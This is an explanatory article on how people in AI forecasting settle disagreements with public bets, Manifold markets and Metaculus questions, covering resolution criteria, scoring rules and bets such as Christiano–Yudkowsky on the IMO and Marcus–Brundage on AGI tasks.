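# Settling disagreements about AI with public bets, Manifold markets and Metaculus questions

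## What the practice asks of people, and the argument over it

People who study or worry about the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how fast the systems will improve, what they will do to jobs and whether they threaten human survival. In the AI safety community, and among professional and amateur forecasters, people often respond to such disagreements by proposing a bet. The two sides may bet publicly, under their own names and on announced terms. Or someone may post the question on Manifold, a website where people trade on future events with play money, or on Metaculus, which collects and scores probability forecasts. Supporters hope that events will show who was right, and that people who expect this will talk more carefully in the meantime.

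### From a claim to a question

Nobody can lose an argument about the claim "AI is going to put a lot of people out of work soon", because people can stretch "a lot" and "soon" to fit whatever happens. Forecasters turn a claim like this into a statement that observers can later judge true or false, a process they call operationalization. The statement needs an event and a date, such as the US unemployment rate reaching 8% in any month up to December 2029. It also needs a source. There is more than one unemployment rate, so the parties settle on the headline monthly rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as first published. Finally, it needs a judge, who decides what to do if the Bureau skips a month or changes its definitions. The written rules are called the resolution criteria, and the judge's declaration of the outcome is called the resolution.

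The finished question no longer mentions AI. A banking crisis could push unemployment to 8% even if AI played no part. AI could also drive millions of people to stop looking for work, and the headline unemployment rate would not count them. Adding "because of AI" would restore the original meaning, but the judge would then have to rule on causes, which would reopen the original dispute.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively if a question's criteria had been met, a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". The guidelines suggest covering the vague idea with several specific questions. For the jobs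 claim, that would mean asking about wages and labor-force participation as well as unemployment.

### Who writes the question and who judges it

Two people who bet against each other have to agree on the wording, odds, stakes and judge themselves, and each has to trust the other to pay.

On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and they normally resolve it themselves. According to Manifold's FAQ, creators can use their own judgment, so even "will I enjoy this?" can be a market, and moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. New users get 1,000 units of play money, called mana and written Ṁ, which they cannot convert to cash. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the jobs question has a 30% chance of resolving YES will want YES shares at Ṁ0.20, expecting to make Ṁ0.10 on each. Buying them pushes the price up, which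 is why people read the price as a probability. An automated market maker fills most trades from a pool of mana, initially funded by the creator's fee, so those trades don't need another person on the other side. A bigger pool gives the market more liquidity, meaning that people can trade more without moving the price far.

Some questions can't be settled by a bet, including the one that worries many AI safety researchers most. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a market that can never be resolved, and lets moderators exclude such markets from the site's rankings.

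Metaculus controls the wording much more tightly. Any user can propose a question, but volunteer moderators edit it before it opens, and only the site's administrators can resolve it. Users state probabilities instead of trading, and Metaculus combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow the text as written. Administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording didn't cover them. Neither kind of question is scored, so bad wording can leave years of forecasts without a score.

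### What odds and scores reveal

In 2013 two economists at George Mason University, Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, bet on US unemployment. Another economist, Scott Sumner, quotes the terms in The Money Illusion's *Who predicted what, when and why*: if the rate fell below 5% before September 2033, Cowen would immediately owe Caplan $10, and otherwise Caplan would owe Cowen $1 on that date. Let p be Cowen's probability that the rate would never fall below 5%. The bet was worth p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 to him, which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Caplan needed to think only that a fall below 5% had more than a 9% chance. He could have expected to lose and still have been sensible to accept. So odds put a limit on what each side believes, without giving the exact number. (They also show how little the money mattered, since Cowen stood to gain one dollar in twenty years' time.)

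A bet is evidence of the bettor's beliefs only if the bettor has no offsetting position. Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, recalled there in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that the economist Noah Smith had once arranged bets with two people so that he could not lose. Both opponents thought he was a fool, and they could learn nothing about his beliefs from the bets. Tabarrok thought such cases were rare because most personal bets have no matching asset to hedge with.

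A scoring rule can reveal the exact probability a forecaster has in mind. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that under a "proper" rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting her real belief. Simply awarding her the probability she gave to the actual outcome isn't proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If she believes 80% and reports r, she expects 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), which is highest when she reports 100%. Metaculus uses logarithms instead. For a yes-or-no question, its baseline score works out to 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so 50% scores 0 and certainty, if correct, scores 100. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, so she expects 28 on average. If she exaggerates and reports 99%, she gains 99 or loses 564, and her expected score falls to −34. If she is too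 cautious and reports 70%, she expects only 24.

If forecasters believe an event has probability q and report r, their expected score rises and falls with q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r). The slope of this expression, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only where r = q, so they maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus also averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so a forecaster cannot get the full score by waiting until the answer is obvious.

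### A tax on empty talk

The best-known argument for betting comes from a dispute at the New York Times in 2012. Nate Silver, whose blog the paper hosted, had a forecasting model that gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election. When Silver offered one of his critics a bet, the paper's public editor objected. Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. He argued that Silver should have been happy to take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1, so a coin toss could have chosen the side. He also suggested that the paper bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election.

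The "tax" is the money a pundit expects to lose by betting on a probability he doesn't believe. If he says 80% but privately thinks 60%, betting at his announced odds means risking $4 to win $1, and by his private estimate he will lose $1 on average (0.4 × $4 − 0.6 × $1). A pundit who believes 80% expects to break even. Tabarrok added in 2013 that a tax also reduces the supply of whatever is taxed, so people who may have to bet on their words choose them more carefully. This is probably the stronger half of the argument, because it works even if nobody ever bets.

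Caplan made a different argument, that a betting record shows more than a single bet. He concedes in *What a Bet Shows* (Bet On It) that one bet proves little, and compares it to one tennis match, whereas a long run of wins is more like a ranking. He had by then won 14 out of 14. If each bet had been a coin flip, the chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 16,384. But a commenter named Dylan pointed out on a later Caplan post at Econlib (2021) that Caplan essentially bets on the status quo and finds people who will give him even odds. Someone who bets at even odds on fourteen events that are each 90% likely will win every bet about 23% of the time. Such a record shows skill at finding overconfident opponents, but it doesn't show that the winner forecasts better than a well-informed market.

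In the same 2021 post, Caplan claims that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. This seems too strong, because a person may refuse out of religious conviction, dislike of risk, or doubt that the other side will pay.

### Cowen's objections

Cowen had been arguing with Caplan about this since at least 2009, when he worried that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". He also said that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan quoted him at Econlib (2009) and replied that the duty taxes only those who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. As for investments, an index fund combines many beliefs about the economy, while a bet isolates one. Caplan has the stronger argument, because nobody could work out from a person's pension fund what she thinks about unemployment in 2029.

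Cowen's other complaint, which he made after losing, has held up better. In January 2016 unemployment fell to 4.9%, and Caplan announced at Econlib (2016) that he had won with almost 18 years to spare. Cowen paid and admitted that he had stressed the unemployment rate at the expense of other labor-market indicators. But he also wrote that betting locks people into positions, gets them rooting for an outcome and makes the result a judgment of the bettors' relative status. He thought Caplan's premise that labor markets usually return to normal fairly quickly was still open to doubt, because wages were weak and employment had only partly recovered. In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), he concluded, "I feel I'm the one who won the bet," because he was the only one admitting error.

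Caplan answered each objection at Econlib. He argued that being locked into a position is good if it means having to state one, and that rooting for an outcome is harmless when neither side can affect it. He also thought that occasionally celebrating a win in public does less damage than the habits of pundits who never say in advance what would show they were wrong. His Bettor's Oath, which he had quoted at Econlib (2013), forbids the winner to shame the loser.

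Both men can cite this episode in their favor. Without the bet, Cowen might never have had to say publicly which indicator had misled him. But the bet settled a narrower question than the one they cared about, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who are outside the labor force. The jobs question above could miss mass unemployment for the same reason. Sumner says he would have sided with Caplan on the unemployment rate, but he shared Cowen's doubts about public bets and advised readers to look more at the reasoning behind a forecast than at who got it right.

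### The 2022 dispute over track records

The sharpest version of this argument in AI forecasting appeared in May 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It was aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. When the Metaculus forecast for an early form of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks) moved years closer that spring, Yudkowsky mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He had published no forecast on the question. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared him to a pundit who always says trouble is brewing and takes credit after each crash. Jotto999 argued that anyone who wants a forecaster's prestige must register forecasts in advance, word them so that people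 agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many resolved questions. If the events she rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, more than eighty of those forecasts must resolve before her results are two standard errors above 60%.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and within a month it did. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, answered that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A user called artifex added that the prediction was too easy to earn much credit, and later gave figures to support this. The community's date for general AI was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 that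 September, before it moved back to 2038.

Others defended the idea that people can judge expertise without a scored record. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, complained that Jotto999 was holding one man to a standard that almost nobody in the field accepted. He estimated that even a hundred past predictions about AI benchmarks from every influential figure in the effective altruism movement would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence for weighing their reasoning about AGI. But he said that finding someone who predicted progress in machine learning very well for years would change his mind about the larger dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took a middle position. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but said that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him.

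Bensinger is right that short-range benchmark questions are weak evidence about someone's judgment of the distant future, but the old debates people use instead are hard to score. In the same thread, commenters reassessed Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI would take off suddenly. Zack M. Davis cited a prediction of Hanson's that language models had clearly falsified. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had the better of the debate overall, but found his picture of a small group suddenly overtaking the world even less plausible than it had looked in 2008. Even with fourteen years of hindsight, these informed readers had to argue over how much each point should count, which is the kind of dispute Jotto999's rules are meant to prevent.

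### How many people actually do it

Few people meet the standard. A later commenter on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* agreed with its main point but said that relatively few people in the community have significant track records, and that the community still does far better than most. Public bets are even rarer. The *Betting* page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, collects posts about such bets and lists nine from 2022 to 2025. Two of the titles announce bets, both made by Vasco Grilo. The page surely misses some bets, but its short list hardly suggests that public betting is a general custom.

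People more commonly forecast without attaching their names to a public dispute. In a 2025 letter to investors, Manifold wrote that a significant fraction of its active users came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Metaculus has tried to hold public figures accountable even though they never signed up, with pages that record their predictions beside the community's forecasts.

In an exchange reproduced at Econlib (2013), Caplan explained the shortage of bets by saying that getting wrong people to bet "is like pulling teeth". Christiano, who had tried to arrange bets himself, gave a more sympathetic explanation. By the time of the LessWrong dispute, he and Yudkowsky had managed to agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he expected its result to be mostly noise. He wrote that a quick bet leaves a person exposed to objections he hasn't thought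 of yet, and that opponents can use a loss against him more easily than he can boast of a win. He suspected that both of them would end up worse off socially, whoever won.

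## Bets between named people

### One bit from the Math Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how abruptly AI would advance, which led to a bet that Christiano expected to be mostly noise. Christiano expected a period of very fast economic growth before humans lost control of AI, while Yudkowsky thought the decisive jump could come without such growth. They looked for nearer events on which their predictions differed, and found very few. Yudkowsky listed outcomes that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

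Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students, as the subject of their bet. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. They put up no money.

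Both men thought gold unlikely, so Christiano measured the credit in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08), or exactly 1 bit, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. These amounts are the differences between their logarithmic scores, under the same kind of rule that Metaculus uses. The two sides would break even if the probability of gold were about 11.6%, between their forecasts. By his own forecast, each man expected to gain only about a twentieth of a bit.

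Christiano invited Yudkowsky to give a higher probability and claim more credit, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits if right and lost 0.9 if wrong.

Christiano first suggested that a bit meant that people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won. A commenter thought 5% more weight would be about right, given how little effort either man had put into the question. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's.

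He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which few bettors do. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt one) from 30% to 50%. These are large changes, given that he also described the contest as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

By early 2025, traders on the Manifold market that followed the bet were arguing about its terms. Yudkowsky had once spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", so some thought a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that only the 2025 contest would count, then clarified the other terms in more than a thousand words. The system had to exist before 15 July, finish each day's problems within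 4.5 hours and solve enough of them completely, with no partial credit. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He doubted that several of these clauses would ever be needed. He also said he would have given 10%, not 8%, if companies had been free to attempt the 2025 problems until December.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Manifold lists the market as resolving on 9 December, but a commenter on Christiano's post had reported the resolution by mid-November, so the December date must reflect some later change.

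Christiano's other forecast held up. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and he had fixed a rule for choosing that problem, which was usually problem 6. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, though not within contest time. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and in that case his rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. Christiano got no credit for the forecast because Yudkowsky had never given a competing number. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 contest, so the forecast would have failed if it had covered one more year.

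*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the gold medals showed very little. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates the difficulty of IMO problems, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and problem 6 at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI concluded that the companies had mainly shown better reliability, since each model got one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

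This is a fair account of what someone following AI closely learned in July 2025, but Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts in 2021. By 2025 Christiano described public progress in mathematics as close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for that surprise, even though it built up over the years before the medals.

Luck still played a part. Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that with four contests to try, at least one would probably suit machines. Daniel Paleka, a former IMO silver medallist, warned him that on a paper like 2015's, a specialized AI might score 35 points out of 42 with no chance of solving problem 6. The 2025 models also scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, though they were language models, not the specialized solvers Paleka had in mind.

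Christiano had no clear explanation for why he and Yudkowsky agreed on only one bet. He had listed adverse selection among the hazards of betting, and in 2025 he said that it had affected this bet. Someone who offers many opinions lets an opponent pick the worst of them, and Yudkowsky had picked the one he most disagreed with. Christiano had competed at the IMO himself, and he thought people tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are. His first reaction in 2021 had been that an AI winning gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he had misjudged the difficulty of the contest rather than the progress of AI, and he revised his view within the week after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs.

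The original argument is about as open as it was before the bet. AI systems reached silver level at the IMO in 2024, gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026, which is fast progress but hardly abrupt. Yudkowsky won a bet about how soon AI would reach a certain level, but the steady progress arguably fits Christiano's view better. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement was about.

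### Seven milestones against short timelines

In April 2022 a post in the same community put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years at more than 30%. Its author urged the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The forecasting researchers Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favor for 2030.

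Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 deadline.

Matthew Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because of the odds. If p is the probability that no more than one milestone happens, his side's expected profit was p × $1,500 − (1 − p) × $500, which is positive whenever p is above 25%. At 40%, he would probably lose but would gain $300 on average. A few months later, after a jump in AI scores on one of the benchmarks, he lowered his chances of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. Those are the break-even points, so both bets then had an expected value of zero for him. A reader who knew only that Barnett had bet against short timelines would have badly misjudged his beliefs.

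The same arithmetic gave people on the other side a reason to refuse. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two milestones would happen. One commenter pointed out that someone who put a 30% chance on dangerous AI could agree with the entire alarming post and still decline the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely. Other readers complained that the offer included no argument for long timelines. He answered that people would make fewer bets if every bet had to come with an essay.

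Barnett later went through the milestones one by one and found something wrong with nearly all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | State on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, so 80% doesn't show much competence | Average well above 80%, but unclear for every single subject |
| A training run worth $1 billion at cloud prices, or one using over 10³⁰ calculations | Computing power was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there | No agreed estimate |
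| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with no calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Met |
| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Probably met |
| Gold at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still seemed a sound choice | Not met |
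| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime | Not met |

The two mathematics milestones were enough to decide both the 2026 and 2030 bets. But Barnett had conceded on 16 March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, long before either milestone was reached. Barnett thought any win would be on a technicality, and he preferred to pay. One of the winners took the money but offered to reverse the payment if events turned out differently.

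The early concessions partly answer a critic's objection in the original thread that if Barnett and Besiroglu were wrong, nobody would learn it from the bet until it was dangerously late. Barnett announced within seven months that he would probably lose, and explained why. He had trusted other people's descriptions of MATH as a difficult benchmark, and changed his mind when he downloaded the problems and read them. He also discovered that the widely quoted low score of 6.9% came from GPT-2, already an old and small model. The money at stake probably made him examine his evidence more closely than he would have in an ordinary disagreement.

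After losing, Barnett did not adopt the view he had bet against, but he did move his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047. He said he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. A bet that no more than one milestone will happen can fail in many worlds where AGI is still decades away, so losing did not commit him to the three-to-seven-year view, although one commenter thought he should have adopted it. But Barnett had therefore chosen a test he could fail without giving up his main belief. He said he chose benchmarks because people who expected a sudden takeoff would accept them too, and that writing a good bet about timelines had turned out to be "really, really hard".

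The alarming post's author retracted it soon after the offer appeared. He regretted that the post hadn't been constructive, praised the bet as a better way to disagree, and in the same comment said he would take the 2026 side at even odds. He was right about the milestones, but at least at first, the offer chastened him more than the people who were wrong about them.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

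The third bet, which is still open, is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who expects very fast progress and had left OpenAI two months before they announced the bet. Their announcement, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), lists ten tasks that Marcus had proposed as tests of AGI. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so this bet is much closer to the real dispute than the other two.

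Brundage gave Marcus 10 to 1 odds, the same as Cowen gave Caplan on unemployment, so he comes out ahead on average only if AI has more than a 91% chance of managing eight tasks. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000.

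Each man has also promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the winner gains only the right to choose where the money goes. The break-even probability stays the same if they would have given the money away anyway, but losing matters less when the other man's charity is also a good one. Their reputations are also at risk, so Brundage may have cared more about stating his confidence clearly than about getting good odds.

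Capable adults or trained professionals can do seven of the tasks. An AI must follow a new film, and a new novel, well enough to answer questions about plot and motives. It must master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles set in the game's world. It must write obituaries of New York Times quality and persuasive legal briefs, without inventing facts or cases. It must write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The other three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so he needs at least one of these three even if AI does the other seven.

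A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the outcome. They will ask whether a task was feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody did it. This protects Brundage from losing because nobody attempted a task with no commercial value, but it means the judges must guess the results of experiments that nobody ran. The parties have already revised one task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. They replaced "arbitrary" proofs with a test on 20 papers, all of which the AI must get right, and left one of the limits to be announced later.

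Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading test but not four of the ten.

Much has changed since then, especially in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A system that can do this can probably formalize published proofs as well, though 20 out of 20 is a strict standard. The proof is also the best candidate so far for the discovery task, if the judges count mathematics as science. But it may not meet the requirement of "little or no human involvement", because VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.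 Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that OpenAI's October results in mathematics might be a real step toward AGI, or might only exploit a field where software can check the answers.

AI looks close to completing the video game task. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence considered not far from a typical ten-year-old's time. A month later AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. However, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence in July that models learned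 from repeated play of a complex board game. That test came before Astra, and it measured improvement over many plays, whereas the bet requires an AI to master a game's basics within hours and then solve original puzzles in it.

The writing tasks are the weakest part of Brundage's side of the bet. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) said in September that the best humans can produce Pulitzer-worthy writing and AI can't. It also said that AI systems still make things up, which would count against them on the obituaries and legal briefs. Marcus has a stake in the outcome, but *hurtling through 2026*, which finds most of the year's progress impressive, also notes how poor AI agents' writing still is.

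If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, Brundage will need it to succeed at all eight remaining tasks, including the discovery. If each task had an independent 95% chance, which is generous for the discovery, he would win about 66% of the time. The tasks aren't independent, since a better model helps with all of them, so his chances would be somewhat higher, but he needed a 91% chance to justify the odds he gave.

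## How the wording of a question decides the answer

Marcus and Brundage gave a panel of judges the final decision on their ten tasks. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus relies on written tests instead. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020, and by the second half of 2026 about 1,800 people had made forecasts on it. They are forecasting the date when one system passes four particular tests, but news stories such as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* treat the median forecast as the date when forecasters expect human-like AI.

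### Four tests for one system

The author picked tasks that a typical college graduate would find easy.

| Test | What the system must do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass as human under the conditions of the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to understand | Met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile (600 points in 2016) from images of the pages, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met, training condition doubtful |
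| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Still missing from a March 2026 tally |

A typical Winograd schema says that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and asks what "it" is.

One piece of software has to pass all four tests. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that combining four specialized programs wouldn't count. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a tally shared by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The tally credits GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a weak form of the Turing test, which leaves only the Atari game. Because those are three different models, the question would stay open even if a fourth one finished the game.

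The Turing test is the hardest to assess, partly because the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, last ran in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reconstructs the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, each of the four judges had 25 minutes to question one bot and one human. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges could only guess, each would be wrong half the time, and the bot would have an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four.

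Metaculus' administrators have said they read this criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is much stricter than the weak test in Mollick's tally. Such judges can keep probing any weakness they find, including some that have little to do with intelligence. Steve Worswick, whose bot won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. A judge could also ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognize a commercial chatbot by its polite lecture. A company would probably have to train a special version that hides its knowledge and drops its usual manners to pass the test, and it is hard to see who would buy it.

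The SAT requirement has a similar problem. AI systems that get full marks at the IMO can easily do school mathematics, but they have very likely trained on more than ten SAT exams, which would exceed the question's limit, and developers seldom disclose enough for anyone to check. A strict administrator could refuse to credit any of them.

Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026, most likely because the Turing test is strict and there had been no public demonstration by a single system. Models that can finish Pokémon could probably handle Montezuma's Revenge, but someone would have to test one under the stated conditions and publish the result.

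### Waiting for somebody to run the test

Before DeepMind announced Gato in May 2022, David Johnston's main doubt about the question was whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, since the combination might never become an exciting area of research. His forecast was 2034 when the community's was 2042. Gato was a single neural network that could chat, describe pictures and play Atari games. After the announcement he moved to 2026, partly in deference to the community, as he explained in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*.

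Johnston treats the resolution date as the date when AI could first pass the tests if somebody made a focused effort, plus the further wait until somebody makes that effort. Gato led him to shorten his estimate of the wait, but it need not have changed his view of when AI could first pass. His eight-year jump therefore doesn't show that he changed his mind about how fast AI was improving.

Kokotajlo thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. This is a fair criticism of anyone whose estimate of C jumped in May 2022. It is a weaker criticism of Johnston, because a forecaster can't tell from published components whether anybody will assemble them.

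Johnston's 2026 date now looks too early, and his original worry seems to have held up better than the forecast that replaced it. AI now far exceeds what the Winograd and SAT tests require, but the question still hasn't resolved. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible?* suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile to do so.

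### A harder question, and two moving dates

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its tasks need only be possible for some humans, so they can be much harder than those in the first question. Manifold has a copy for traders under the same title, which quotes from the original. As in the first question, a single system must do everything. It must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions or a demonstration, show expertise in many fields and pass difficult tests of reasoning.

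The medians for both questions have moved a long way, as The Decoder's account and later copies of the Metaculus pages show.

| Date of reading | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About a year before the 2023 reading | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
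| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both medians also moved unevenly between these readings. The first had fallen to 2036 by February 2021 before rising back to 2042. The second was April 2030 in February 2025, and by that October it had risen by three years.

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later between October 2025 and June 2026, so it was two years away at both readings. A forecast does this when forecasters see the same chance of success in every remaining year. If the median wait is two years, that chance is 1 − √0.5, or about 29% a year. On balance, forecasters had learned nothing about this question from eight months of AI progress. That makes sense if much of the uncertainty is about when somebody will run the tests, but it would be strange if they were forecasting AI's ability alone. In the second half of 2026, the date then moved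 almost ten months earlier, and the date for general AI moved more than two years earlier.

A third Metaculus forecast shows the effect of wording more clearly. It asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and in the second half of 2026 the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The sum is rough, because medians don't strictly add and far fewer people had answered the third question. Taken at face value, though, it implies that forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive before general AI. One possible explanation is that a superintelligence could exist for a while before anybody connected it to a robot and had it build a model car, as the general AI question requires.

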